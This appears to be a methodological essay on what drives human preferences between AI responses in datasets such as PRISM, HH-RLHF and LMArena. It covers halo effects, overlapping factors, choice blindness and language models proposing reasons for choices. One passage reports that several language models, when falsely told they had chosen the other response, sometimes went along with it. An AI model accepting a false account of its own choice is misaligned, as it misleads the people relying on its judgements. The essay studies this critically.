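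A long list also makes false discoveries likely. If none of 84 features mattered, about four would still pass an ordinary 5% significance test. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.0006 for each.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found that, in PRISM, which model had written the responses affected the reward models' behaviour more than any block of text features did. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants to name factors, because models differ in many ways at once, and an effect attributed to a named feature may come from other things the same models do well. In Prolific's analysis, a response that was one standard deviation more sycophantic (flattering or too ready to agree) had 1.33 times the odds of winning, but this fell to 1.12 once Prolific added a term for each model's overall strength. That change lowers the more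 sycophantic response's win rate against an otherwise equal response from 57% to 53%. The equivalent drop for achieving the user's goal is from 60% to 56%.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) examined features that seem useless on their own for predicting which response people prefer. In HH-RLHF, the correlation with being preferred was about 0.017 for positive sentiment and −0.007 for politeness. Preferred responses were only 16 characters longer on average, and refusals were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Yet adding length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt to a reward model raised its accuracy at picking the preferred response from 72% to 83%. Each of the four features helped when added alone, from refusal (74%) to toxicity (78%). Oprea and Bâra attribute the gains to the features interacting with each other and with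 the text.

If raters reward refusals of dangerous requests and penalise refusals of harmless ones, refusals can be equally common among winning and losing responses even though they decide many choices. The weight raters give to refusal then depends on the prompt, which is the kind of variation an analyst looking for task-dependent factors hopes to find. Oprea and Bâra didn't test whether this occurs here.

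A factor that affects preference can also show almost no correlation with it when scores vary much more between prompts than between the two responses to a prompt. Suppose warmth scores have a standard deviation of 10 across prompts, but the two responses to each prompt differ by only 1. If the warmer response wins 80% of the time, the correlation between warmth and being preferred, calculated over all responses, is only 0.03. Using the difference in warmth within each pair reveals the effect. A correlation near zero across a whole dataset is therefore a poor reason to drop a factor from the list.

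I would also be careful with the figures. Oprea and Bâra report refusal rates of 72 to 73%, which seems far too high for conversations with an assistant trained to be helpful. In HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected versions each repeat the whole conversation before the final reply. If they measured whole entries, most of the text was the same in both versions, which would also help explain why the results for the two are so similar.

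### The halo effect

The scores for different factors are often not separate measurements, because a rater's overall impression of a response influences how they rate its individual qualities (the halo effect).

Hosking and colleagues noticed this through an attention check. In some pairs, one response was the same model's answer to a different prompt. For example, instructions for repotting a plant might appear under a request to describe a camera. Annotators rightly marked such responses as less relevant. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms, and a true sentence about repotting is true under any prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators formed a poor first impression and then expected to find errors. Ratings for repetition, refusal and formatting didn't get worse, perhaps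 because those errors are easier to see.

The halo effect can reverse cause and effect in a regression. Someone who prefers response A for its tone may then rate it as more accurate. The analyst finds that accuracy predicts the choice and attributes to accuracy an effect that came from tone. Hosking and colleagues reduced this risk by having one group of people mark the errors and another give the overall ratings. Some risk remains, since an assertive tone may impress both groups.

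LLM annotators show the halo effect too. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in them than in trained human raters, and found that scoring each quality in a separate call halved it.

### One factor, or a form that can't separate several

HUMAINE participants answer all five questions about a pair of models themselves, one after another. Prolific ran a factor analysis on the answers, a method that looks for a small number of unseen scores that would explain why the ratings rise and fall together. A single factor explained 65% of the variance in the five ratings. If every two ratings had the same correlation r, the largest component would explain (1 + 4r) / 5 of the variance, so 65% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Prolific interprets the factor as one holistic sense of which model the person preferred, and calls it a halo effect. (It also notes that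 the figure is close to the best accuracy its models reached in predicting choices.)

A single factor in the ratings doesn't show that people care about only one thing. One of the five ratings is the overall winner, which is supposed to reflect the other four, so some of the overlap is by design. The qualities may also occur together in the responses, because a better model tends to be better at most things. And people may have different reasons for their preferences in different tasks. If they judged coding answers purely on correctness and condolence notes purely on warmth, and let that verdict influence every other rating, factor analysis would find one strong factor in both tasks and would not reveal the difference between them.

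Evidence suggests that the form separates the qualities to some extent. Petrova and colleagues report that the four specific questions came from a factor analysis in a pilot study. In their results, Grok 3 ranked second for task performance but eighth for communication style. In about 17% of the votes that Prolific analysed, at least one specific rating went against the person's overall choice, for example when someone preferred the friendlier model but thought the other did the task better. In another 41%, the person saw a difference on some qualities and rated the rest a tie.

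More plausibly, several factors influence the choice and the form measures them poorly. Researchers could test this by having a different group of people answer each question. Any correlations that remained would have to come from the responses or from impressions that the groups share. Those that disappeared would have come from the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a response influences every score they give it.

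### The cost of overlapping factors

Even perfectly accurate scores can overlap. Longer answers tend to be more complete, and Hu and colleagues found that fluent, clear summaries also tended to contain fewer invented facts. When the differences on two factors have a correlation of r, the standard error of each weight is larger than it would be without the correlation by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²)

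At r = 0.8, the standard errors are 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, times as large, so the analyst needs 2.78 times as many comparisons to compensate. At r = 0.95, they are 3.2 times as large, and the analyst needs more than ten times as many comparisons.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 comparisons between evenly matched responses, and the true weights per standard deviation are 0.4 for completeness and 0.2 for length. If the two factors are uncorrelated, each weight has a standard error of about 0.06. If their correlation is 0.8, that rises to about 0.11, and the difference between the weights has a standard error of 0.20, as large as the difference itself. The sum of the weights, 0.6, has a standard error of only 0.07. The analyst can therefore be confident that completeness and length together affect preferences, but can't tell which matters more.

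Leaving out one of the factors makes the standard errors smaller but the results less accurate. Suppose that only completeness matters, with a weight of 0.5, and that its correlation with length is 0.8 in coding answers and 0.2 in condolence notes. An analyst who scores only length will find a weight of about 0.4 for coding and 0.1 for condolence notes. Length will seem to matter more in coding, though it has no influence in either task. The tournament in *DecipherPref* and the τ scores in PROFILE both measure each factor without holding the others constant, so the differences they show between kinds of text could have arisen this way.

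Estimating separate weights for each task doesn't solve this if completeness is missing from the list. Listing both length and completeness doesn't help much either, unless the data include enough pairs in which the longer answer isn't the more complete one, such as a long answer that leaves out half the steps paired with a short one that covers them all.

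## Asking raters for their reasons

An obvious way to separate overlapping factors is to ask raters for their reasons. Someone who picked the longer, more complete response may know whether length or completeness decided it. A stated reason is what a rater says made them choose a response, or what they say matters to them in general.

Researchers ask raters for their reasons in several ways. Before PRISM's participants saw any responses, they rated from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that a model be factual, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, they rated how much each of seven qualities had mattered in their choice of the best response and added a comment, typically about 25 words long. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had annotators tick one of five reasons after each choice: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful,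 or other. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in their own words.

Raters' general priorities are easy to collect but poorly suited to finding differences between tasks, because a single rating for warmth has to cover both condolence notes and code. People also tend to rate every quality as important. PRISM's participants gave helpfulness an average of 89.6, factuality 88.7 and fluency 86.8, and 33 of them gave all seven qualities the same rating.

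When raters give a reason after each choice, the reason is tied to a specific prompt, so analysts can compare reasons between tasks. Reasons ticked from a list are easy to count, but the list limits the answers. If it doesn't include layout, a rater who liked a response for its layout would have to tick "other" or, perhaps more likely, "more helpful". Raters can mention anything in written comments, but someone then has to sort the comments into categories, and a rater's not mentioning length is weak evidence that length had no influence.

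### Why a sincere reason can be wrong

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977. People compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. They described nonexistent differences between the stockings instead.

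Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. When asked for a reason, they use a theory of what would make a person choose one thing over another. Their answer is correct if the theory is, but wrong when the real cause is something they wouldn't think of, such as position or length.

This makes it risky to compare stated reasons between tasks. Raters know that a condolence note should be warm and that code should run, so they may give different reasons in the two tasks even if length determined most of their choices in both.

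Psychologists who study judgement check stated reasons with a method called policy capturing. They collect many judgements from one person about cases that differ in known ways, estimate the weight of each factor by regression, and compare these weights with the ones the person reports. Suppose a rater divides 100 points between correctness (70), warmth (20) and length (10). A regression on her choices gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8 per standard deviation, or 37.5, 12.5 and 50 points when scaled to total 100. She appears to greatly underestimate how much length affects her choices. But if longer answers are usually more complete, and she counts completeness as part of correctness, her report may be accurate and the analyst may have chosen the wrong factors.

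Noise can also make self-knowledge look worse than it is. The correlation between reported and estimated weights can't be expected to exceed

√(reliability of the reports × reliability of the estimates)

Reliability here is the share of the variance that isn't random error. If the reports have a reliability of 0.8 and the estimates 0.2, the maximum correlation between them is 0.4, so a correlation of 0.3 would be three quarters of the maximum. Estimates from a few conversations per person can easily have a reliability below 0.2, as they did in PRISM.

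### Justifying a response they had rejected

Wu tested how far people's explanations depend on what they chose, using a method called choice blindness. Fifty people on Prolific each read 20 prompts from HH-RLHF, with two responses to each, and picked the better response. After 10 of the 20 choices, Wu showed them one response alone on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. On four of these ten pages, the response was the one they had rejected.

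In 182 of the 200 swapped trials (91%), participants wrote a justification without pointing out the swap. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants didn't point out any of their four swaps. One participant had picked a response that explained the name "morning star" through the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

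Wu used language models, with manual checks, to work out which response each justification was about.

| Justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Matches the response the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matches the swapped response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 justifications in the third row are the clearest evidence against taking explanations at face value, because in them people gave specific reasons for preferring something they had just rejected. Analysts couldn't have filtered out such answers by length or writing time, because the justifications in undetected trials resembled genuine ones in both.

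In the 69 cases in the second row, however, participants described the response they had really chosen while looking at a different one, so they seem to have remembered something about why they chose it. It would therefore be wrong to say that people invented their reasons 91% of the time. Some may also have noticed a swap and said nothing. Eleven participants objected at least once, and another nine described the swap only in a questionnaire afterwards.

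The experiment provides much less evidence about the choices themselves. Participants chose before the swap, and Wu never asked them to judge the same pair again, so we don't know whether they would have chosen differently a second time. Wu reports that participants agreed with HH-RLHF's original labels only 56.1% of the time. That may mean many choices were close to random, but people with firm and differing tastes would also disagree with each other.

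Wu also trained reward models on data in which some of the choices were deliberately reversed. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be reversed before the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses fell by half. This is an estimate of how much damage wrong labels do, not of how many labels are wrong in an ordinary dataset, where nobody swaps the responses.

Wu's study had a small sample of 50 people. The 95% interval for the share of swaps that went undetected, 86.2% to 94.2%, matches a calculation that treats all 200 trials as independent, but each person contributed four, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The HH-RLHF data dates from 2022, and Wu kept only responses of 50 to 500 characters, many of which may have left readers without a strong preference. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people missed 87% of swaps between photographs of faces,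 but only half to two thirds of the reversals of their own answers on moral issues. People might likewise notice more swaps when the prompts touch on their values. Wu didn't compare tasks, so we can't tell whether people explain their choices better for some tasks than for others.

Asking a language model for its reasons doesn't avoid the problem. Wu had fifteen models choose between responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some models seem to have caught the mistake by rereading their own explanation. When Wu initially asked for a choice without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the mistake 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%.

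### Do people reward what they say matters to them?

Chen and colleagues tested this on PRISM, with 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses. Estimating each person's weights separately would have been too noisy, so they fitted one model in which the weight on an attribute depends on how important the person said it was:

weight on attribute k for person i = β_k + γ_k S_ik

S_ik is how important person i said attribute k was, relative to that person's other importance ratings and in standard deviations of those ratings. β_k is the weight for someone who gave the attribute average importance. If γ_k is positive, people who said they cared more about the attribute also rewarded it more. If γ_k is zero, how much they said they cared doesn't predict how much they rewarded it.

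The result depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the attributes. They tried three measures, and averaged γ over the seven attributes for each:

| Measure of an attribute | Example for factuality | Average γ (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| A text feature chosen to match the survey's wording | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 (0.09) |
| A weighted mix of twelve text features | The mix that best predicts how factual people found a response | 0.33 (0.14) |
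| Other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response | How factual others found that model's responses | 0.85 (0.23) |

People who said that factuality mattered gave higher ratings to models that others found factual, but they didn't rate responses higher for containing more numbers and names. An analyst using only these text features would have concluded that people's stated preferences didn't match their ratings.

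More likely, most of the text features were poor measures. People hardly perceived responses with more numbers and names as more factual (a standardised association of 0.01), but they did perceive longer responses as more factual (0.09). Helpfulness was the clearest exception, since people who rated it as more important did put more weight on relevance to the prompt, the text feature used to measure it.

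Raters' stated priorities seem to be about particular qualities. Models that scored well on one attribute tended to score well on all of them, so the match with other people's perceptions might have reflected only a general liking for good models. To check, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, such as stated safety with perceived creativity. The average γ fell from 0.93, its value when they used perceptions alone, to −0.06.

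But perceptions averaged over many people contain less noise than a feature of a single response, which could explain part of their advantage. They also describe a model as a whole, so an analyst can't use them to identify which differences between two responses led to the higher rating.

### Concrete requests

The survey didn't ask about length, which had the largest weight of any text feature in PRISM's ratings, but participants brought it up in their comments. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find these requests, and found that 7% of participants asked for a shorter answer at least once and 24% asked for a longer one at least once.

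People who more often asked for shorter rather than longer answers in their other conversations tended to put less weight on length. An increase of one standard deviation in how often they did so went with a weight 0.78 points lower, against an average of 5.56. With only requests from earlier conversations, the difference was 0.68 points, so people weren't just describing ratings they had already given. Relative priorities over the seven attributes added no detectable information about length. The unadjusted importance ratings did, mainly because people who wanted a model to reflect their values rewarded length less, which the researchers hadn't predicted.

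The true link between requests and ratings may be stronger or weaker than this. An independent coder checked a sample of the comments and agreed with about three quarters of the requests that the rules found. But the rules found only about a fifth of the requests that the coder identified, and often missed indirect requests, such as a wish for more examples. Oddly, requests had no detectable relationship to how the person had weighed length in the same conversation.

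Requests also did little to help predict choices. The researchers' basic model, which used no information about the individual, ranked 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Adding a participant's requests from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while combining the stated priorities with the text features lowered it by 0.23. A more flexible model, also without personal information, gained 1.11 points. Concrete requests are better evidence than abstract priorities, but they are rare in short histories like these.

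Other experiments suggest that people have trouble stating their preferences in general terms. Chen and colleagues cite LiteraryTaste, a dataset in which 60 readers each described their reading preferences and then chose one from each of 100 pairs of creative texts. The descriptions were of limited use for modelling the choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people made economic choices and wrote instructions for an AI agent. They then picked which of two agents would decide for them, one informed by their choices and the other by their instructions. They overestimated the difference between the agents and often misjudged which one matched them better.

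### Evidence that reasons carry information

After a conversation, PRISM's participants rated their reasons for choosing a response. These ratings were much more closely related to the perceived quality of the response on the same attribute (a standardised association of 0.55) than to the measured difference in length (0.026) or the matching text feature (0.013).

A halo effect could produce this result if people who liked a response rated it highly on everything. Chen and colleagues therefore entered all seven perceptions together. Each reason was still associated mainly with its own attribute (0.20 to 0.58), while associations with the other attributes averaged 0.00 to 0.07. Participants evidently distinguished between attributes such as creativity and safety when they explained a choice. However, they rated perceptions and reasons at the same time, in similar words, and only for the response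 they had chosen. People who wanted to be consistent, or who were justifying their choice afterwards, would have produced the same pattern.

People also gave similar reasons from one conversation to the next. When each person's conversations were randomly split in half, the reasons from the two halves had correlations of 0.55 to 0.76, depending on the attribute. Stable motives would explain this, but so would a stable belief about oneself or a habit of using the high end of the scale. Adding reasons from other conversations didn't improve predictions of held-out choices, which is some evidence against relying on them.

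Movva and colleagues compared reasons with the responses in a different way. They had an algorithm extract features from the response texts in Community Alignment, without access to anyone's explanations. For 5,000 comparisons, a language model then judged whether the annotator's explanation matched any of the four features on which the pair differed most. It did in 60.4% of cases, against 33.3% for four random features on which the pair didn't differ. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 59.9% and 33.7%.)

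A vague explanation can match almost anything, as the 33.3% chance rate shows. Correcting for chance in the same way as for agreement between annotators gives (60.4 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3), or about 41%. That is a good result for explanations that are often only a few words long. Every feature matched at least 32 explanations.

The match shows that annotators often write about real differences between the responses, but it doesn't show that those differences decided their choices. A participant in Wu's experiment who praised the swapped response for its clear list of steps was also describing a real difference and would have counted as a match. The requests about length in PRISM are stronger evidence on this point, because what people wrote in earlier conversations was related to how they rated later responses.

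### What raters read before they choose

Records of how people read responses can help to rule out some reasons for their preferences. De Langis and colleagues recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs from the "helpful" part of HH-RLHF, with three people per pair. The text was blurred until annotators moved the mouse over it, so the mouse movements recorded what they read, for how long and in what order.

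Annotators often chose before they had read everything. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. A factual error can't influence the choice if the annotator never reads it, which may be one reason factual errors can have a small estimated weight even among people who sincerely say accuracy matters to them. Skipping text could also create false differences between tasks if responses are longer in one task and raters stop reading sooner.

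Annotators reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials and the rejected one in 25.4%. Among those who reread anything, 74.0% returned to the chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this was a final check before submitting. If so, many people may form a preference first and then look for support for it. The passages they read last would then be a better guide to how they explain their choice than to why they made it. The reading order doesn't prove this, since rereading could also have changed someone's mind.

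The traces may also help identify weak preferences. Annotators who went back and forth between the two responses disagreed with others more often, and those who disagreed also read more slowly. However, rereading in general was associated with more agreement. Overall agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Ticking the same reason had no clear relation to agreement (p = 0.055).

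Mouse tracking has limits as a measure of attention. Reading through a small moving window is slower than ordinary reading and may encourage people to skip. Time spent on a sentence also doesn't show what the reader thought of it. One annotator lingered on a bizarre remark about using mayonnaise as a weapon, then chose the response containing it.

### How to ask

Questions should be about things a rater can point to. Asking "Would you have liked this answer to be shorter, longer or about the same?" is better than asking whether conciseness is important. Raters can also highlight the passage that decided their choice, and the analyst can compare it with the text and with a reading trace.

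The best time to ask raters for their reasons is right after they choose, with both responses still on the screen and the chosen one clearly marked. Also asking what was wrong with the rejected response should produce fewer vague answers like "good response". Raters need to be able to say they had no clear reason, or those with a weak preference will have to make one up.

To compare tasks, analysts should ask the same people the same questions in every task. If they want to know people's general priorities, they should ask about each task separately and have people divide 100 points between the qualities, because people tend to rate every quality near the top when each has its own slider. Even then, the answers may reflect what people believe a condolence note or a piece of code should be like, rather than what drives their choices.

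Having to give a reason may affect the choice. Someone who expects to justify a preference could pick the response that is easier to defend, perhaps the more accurate one over the more pleasant one. Analysts can check this by asking for reasons in a random half of the sessions, telling raters at the start whether they will be asked, and estimating the factor weights separately for each half.

Researchers should treat a stated reason as a candidate factor and test it on other comparisons. If raters say they chose coding answers because they were short, they should also favour the shorter answer in later coding comparisons more often than raters who never mention length. If they don't, brevity probably didn't drive their choices.

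## Having a language model propose the reasons

Most datasets contain no explanations from the people who made the choices, and it is usually too late to ask them. A language model can propose reasons instead. The analyst shows it a prompt, the two responses and the choice, and asks what might explain the choice. This can turn up factors that nobody thought to list, and it is cheap. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of about 350,000 model calls, enough for all its results, at $250.

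The full procedure has four steps:

1. **Propose.** A model reads one comparison at a time, including the choice, and writes several possible reasons.
2. **Merge.** The same reason turns up in many wordings, such as "brief" and "gets to the point". The analyst clusters the reasons by their embeddings, or has a model give them consistent names, and keeps one reason per group.
3. **Score.** An LLM annotator reads other comparisons without seeing the choices. For each reason, it marks which response the reason favours, or that the reason doesn't apply.
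4. **Test.** The analyst checks these marks against the choices and keeps the reasons that predict them.

After the first two steps the reasons are still guesses, because many reasons can fit the same choice. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset whose annotators wrote down their reasons. A user typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One model asked for the concern to be rephrased in English. The other asked, at greater length, what "flurk" and "glooben" meant, and the annotator preferred that response. A model that saw only the choice might well propose that the annotator wanted more detail. The annotator's written reason was about tone: the request for English seemed dismissive. (People can also be wrong about their own reasons, so even this doesn't settle the matter.)

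### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses during training. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the choices and look for the constitution c that would best reproduce them:

maximise agreement(p, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

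p stands for the original choices, and p_M(c) for the choices a language model M makes when told to follow constitution c. Agreement is the share of comparisons on which the two match. The best constitution therefore depends on both M and the people who made the original choices.

Findeis and colleagues had a model propose principles for each comparison, grouped them with k-means and drew one at random from each cluster. An LLM annotator then applied each remaining principle to the comparisons. They dropped principles that applied to less than 10% of the data, ranked the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions, and kept the top n. Removing the testing and filtering lowered performance on every dataset they tried, and by more than removing any other part.

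The researchers first tested the method on artificial choices that followed known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs and green to blue. The resulting constitutions often came close to those principles. They then turned to AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons with human choices, using 65 comparisons to write a constitution and another 65 to test it. With the constitution, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often as when it was simply asked for the best output. When the researchers reversed all the human choices, using a constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices from 27% to 66%.

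The method can therefore detect preferences that the model doesn't share. But for ordinary preferences, good agreement is weak evidence for the principles, because the model would have chosen many of the same responses without them.

Findeis and colleagues also tested some principles across datasets. One principle, which favoured neutrality over information, matched the human preference in 58.0% of the PRISM comparisons where it applied, but in only 40.8% of those from LMArena. As with the flippant jokes, a difference in tasks is only one possible explanation.

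### More recent results

Clifford and colleagues ran the method on AlpacaEval, PRISM and LMArena data with six language models. They compared two ways of using a constitution of 30 principles to choose between responses. In one, a language model reads the constitution and picks a response. In the other, each principle that applies gets one vote and the majority wins. They also tested a revised method, ICAI+, which discards weak principles early and has a model rewrite middling ones based on where they succeeded and failed.

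| Method | Who decides | Accuracy on training data | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Language model | 66.4% | 64.5% |
| Original | Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% |
| ICAI+ | Language model | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| ICAI+ | Majority vote | 70.2% | 64.6% |

The held-out figures have margins of error of about two percentage points or slightly more. A coin toss would score 50%.

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote picked the same response in only 73.4% of comparisons. A language model can fill gaps in a constitution with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy doesn't come from the principles. The majority vote can't fill gaps this way, so its accuracy of 60.7% is the better estimate of how much the original principles explain.

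The drop from 69.5% to 60.7% is a sign of overfitting, which was easy to see when DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the principles for AlpacaEval. Half of the selected principles applied to no more than about two of the 520 training comparisons, and at least half were right every time they applied. A principle with no predictive value has a one in four chance of being right about both of two comparisons, so we can expect 25 out of 100 such principles to have perfect accuracy by chance. The selected principles' average accuracy fell from 88.0% on the training data to 59.4% on the test data, where at least half of them applied to none of the 128 comparisons. One AlpacaEval constitution included a preference for "more specific hashtags".

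The wording of a principle also often fails to settle which response it favours. When two different models both marked an original principle as applicable, their choices of the favoured response matched 72.2% of the time. Choices from repeated runs of the same model matched 80.5% of the time.

Constitutions with very different content can predict people's choices about equally well. On PRISM, when a language model used each constitution to choose between responses, DeepSeek's reached a held-out accuracy of 65.7% and GPT-4o mini's reached 66.0%. DeepSeek's principles included understanding the user's concern and paying attention to personal relationships, while GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice on cash flow. An analyst who used only one of these models would have drawn different conclusions about what PRISM's participants wanted, depending on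 the model.

Movva and colleagues tested the original method's top ten principles for each of five datasets. Of the 50 principles, 28 significantly predicted choices when length and the other principles were held constant, compared with 43 of the 50 features from their own embedding-based method. The principles tended to be general, such as answering with "creativity and clarity". None of the LMArena principles mentioned headings and lists, although formatting has a large effect there. The original method can find such factors, since Findeis and colleagues had tested a principle favouring numbered lists, which correctly predicted the preferred response in 62.3% of the LMArena comparisons where it applied. But a short list of top principles may leave them out.

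### Principles with exceptions

Some of the rewritten principles in ICAI+ have exceptions. One favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Another favours examples unless the request is hypothetical or imaginative. These exceptions describe in words how a factor's weight changes with the prompt, which makes the principles especially interesting for studying how preferences vary by task.

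Clifford and colleagues tested each principle as a whole, so we don't know whether the exceptions are right. A model asked to make a rule less ambiguous may add an exception that sounds sensible but that people's choices don't support. An analyst could check whether the preference disappears on the prompts an exception covers. For example, if people still favour concrete details when the prompt asks for brevity, the exception for brevity is wrong.

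Using people's written reasons might reduce the guesswork. Bell and colleagues had a model turn HelpSteer2 annotators' explanations into principles, and added others based on PRISM participants' statements about how AI should behave. In a survey of 51 people, 41 personally preferred the combined constitution to one from Inverse Constitutional AI. However, every answer that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness came from someone who preferred the combined constitution, so its appeal may have come mostly from the PRISM participants' general statements. People can also like a constitution that explains people's choices poorly.

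### From 4,469 reasons to 21 categories

Vodrahalli and colleagues applied the first two steps to 33,000 LMArena conversations. They kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a single exchange and didn't end in a tie. They gave GPT-4o the question, both responses and the person's choice, and asked it for the most likely "stylistic" reasons for that choice. It phrased each reason as a preference for more of some quality, so a preference for short answers became "concise".

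This produced 4,469 distinct reasons. GPT-4o merged them into 230 categories using the same batch method it had used for topics, and the researchers kept the 21 that each occurred in at least 1% of the comparisons. Most comparisons had two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Share of comparisons | Distinct reasons merged into it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 48.2% | 474 |
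| Thoroughness | 39.2% | 414 |
| Accuracy | 28.5% | 248 |
| Concise | 15.3% | 28 |
| Relevance | 15.1% | 202 |
| Engagement | 11.2% | 237 |
| Innovation | 5.2% | 96 |
| Humor | 1.4% | 15 |

The merging was sometimes careless. "Clarity" includes "Situational Awareness" and "Visual or Spatial Imagery", and "Environment" contains reasons about tone and reassurance. An analyst who scored new responses on these names alone would measure something different from the original reasons.

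The categories varied by topic. In computer science and AI, GPT-4o mostly named accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, and hardly ever humour or engagement. In the arts and humanities, it named humour, engagement, innovation and diversity more often than average. It still often named accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness there, but less often than average.

These differences don't show that people weigh the factors differently. GPT-4o named only qualities that it judged the chosen response to have more of. Suppose raters don't care about humour in either subject, but the two responses differ in humour in 20 of every 100 pairs about the arts and 2 of every 100 about computer science. The funnier response would win half of these by chance, so a model explaining the choices could name humour in 10% of the arts comparisons and 1% of the computer science ones. GPT-4o also had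 access to the subject of each question, so it may have named humour more often in the arts because it predicted that people would value humour there.

The same problem affects the model rankings that Vodrahalli and colleagues computed for each category. GPT-3.5 Turbo came first for conciseness and GPT-4 third. But the ranking used only comparisons in which GPT-4o had named conciseness as a reason for the win. If a short answer lost because it was too short, GPT-4o would probably have named thoroughness instead, and the loss wouldn't have counted in the conciseness ranking.

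### What the 50 raters were asked

Vodrahalli and colleagues checked the reasons by giving 50 people on Prolific 20 comparisons each. The researchers told participants that most people preferred Response 1 and asked them to tick every reason that applied. One option came from GPT-4o's explanation of that comparison. The others came from the same category, the same topic, both, or the whole dataset, except for the last option, which was "other reason(s)".

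The raters ticked the reason GPT-4o proposed more than 70% of the time, and much more often than a random one. They ticked "other" 8.35% of the time, so Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the 21 categories cover over 90% of real human preferences.

This conclusion is far too strong. The raters were explaining other people's choices, and they knew which response had won. In one example, the question asked for statements that are true of both cars and computers. One of the reasons offered was that the statements were brief, but another was "concise explanation of the sonnet's theme". Raters could reject the sonnet option as irrelevant without understanding the original user's preferences. Someone who had already ticked a plausible reason also had little reason to tick "other".

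The test shows that GPT-4o's reasons usually describe something people can see in the responses. A harder test would hide the original choice from raters, give them one of GPT-4o's reasons and ask which response it favours. If their answers matched the original choices no more often than chance, the reason would not help predict choices.

### The claim that 21 categories capture 89% of variation

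Vodrahalli and colleagues claim in their abstract that the 21 categories capture over 89% of "preference variation across individuals". Elsewhere they describe the figure as the share of the dataset covered, and as the share of the 4,469 distinct reasons. The last description doesn't match their counts, since the 21 categories contain 2,752 distinct reasons, or about 62%. The figure may instead weight each reason by how often GPT-4o used it.

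On any of these readings, the 89% figure measures coverage. Explaining variation would mean predicting which response each person chooses or how people's choices differ, and the study measured neither. Broader categories also easily increase coverage. A single category called "better answer" would cover every comparison without helping to predict any choice. "Clarity" alone covers almost half of the comparisons, but it would be a useful factor only if an annotator could tell which response was clearer without knowing which one was chosen.

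### HUMAINE's blind test

Prolific had a model explain choices from HUMAINE after seeing them, then turned the explanations into features, such as whether a response is tailored to the user, cites named sources or commits to a recommendation. Prolific then rescored the conversations on these features without information about which side had won. With the new scores, prediction accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points.

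Hiding people's choices from the annotator matters because many judgements are close. Suppose that tailoring doesn't influence which response people choose. In 60 of 100 pairs, one response is obviously more tailored, and it wins 30 times. In the other 40, the annotator is unsure. An annotator who knows the winners and favours them when unsure will mark the winner as more tailored in 70 of the 100 pairs. Without that knowledge, the expected figure is 50.

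Prolific concludes that the model's confident explanations were rationalisations, which may be too sweeping. Prolific was trying to improve a predictor that already reached about 66% using scores for many other qualities. A true reason that overlapped with these scores would have added little, and extra features can make predictions noisier. In a separate analysis, Prolific found that a response one standard deviation better grounded in the user's situation had 1.17 times the odds of winning, even with success at the user's goal held constant. This grounding resembles one of the proposed features, but an improvement of that size raises an even chance of winning only to 54%, too little to change many predictions. Prolific also gives no margin of error for the 1.4 points.

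The result is still a good reason to doubt that the 21 categories explain what drives choices. Both projects had a model explain choices it could see, and when Prolific hid the choices from the model, its explanations didn't help prediction.

### Checks for anyone using this method

The analyst should divide the comparisons into three parts before a model sees any of them, one for proposing reasons, one for selecting them and one for reporting how well they predict preferences. Comparisons from the same person should stay in the same part, and so should comparisons that share a prompt. Each reason should also apply to a minimum number of comparisons, or the analyst will select reasons, such as the presence of hashtags, that match preferences in a few comparisons by chance.

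The next step is to run the whole procedure again with the winners assigned at random. The model will still write convincing reasons, because any two responses differ in some way. If eight reasons survive selection with random winners and ten survive with the real ones, most of the ten are probably false discoveries. A quicker check is to show the model the same pair twice with opposite winners. If it explains one result by thoroughness and the other by conciseness, it has found a measurable preference, but its explanation is not evidence of an expressed preference.

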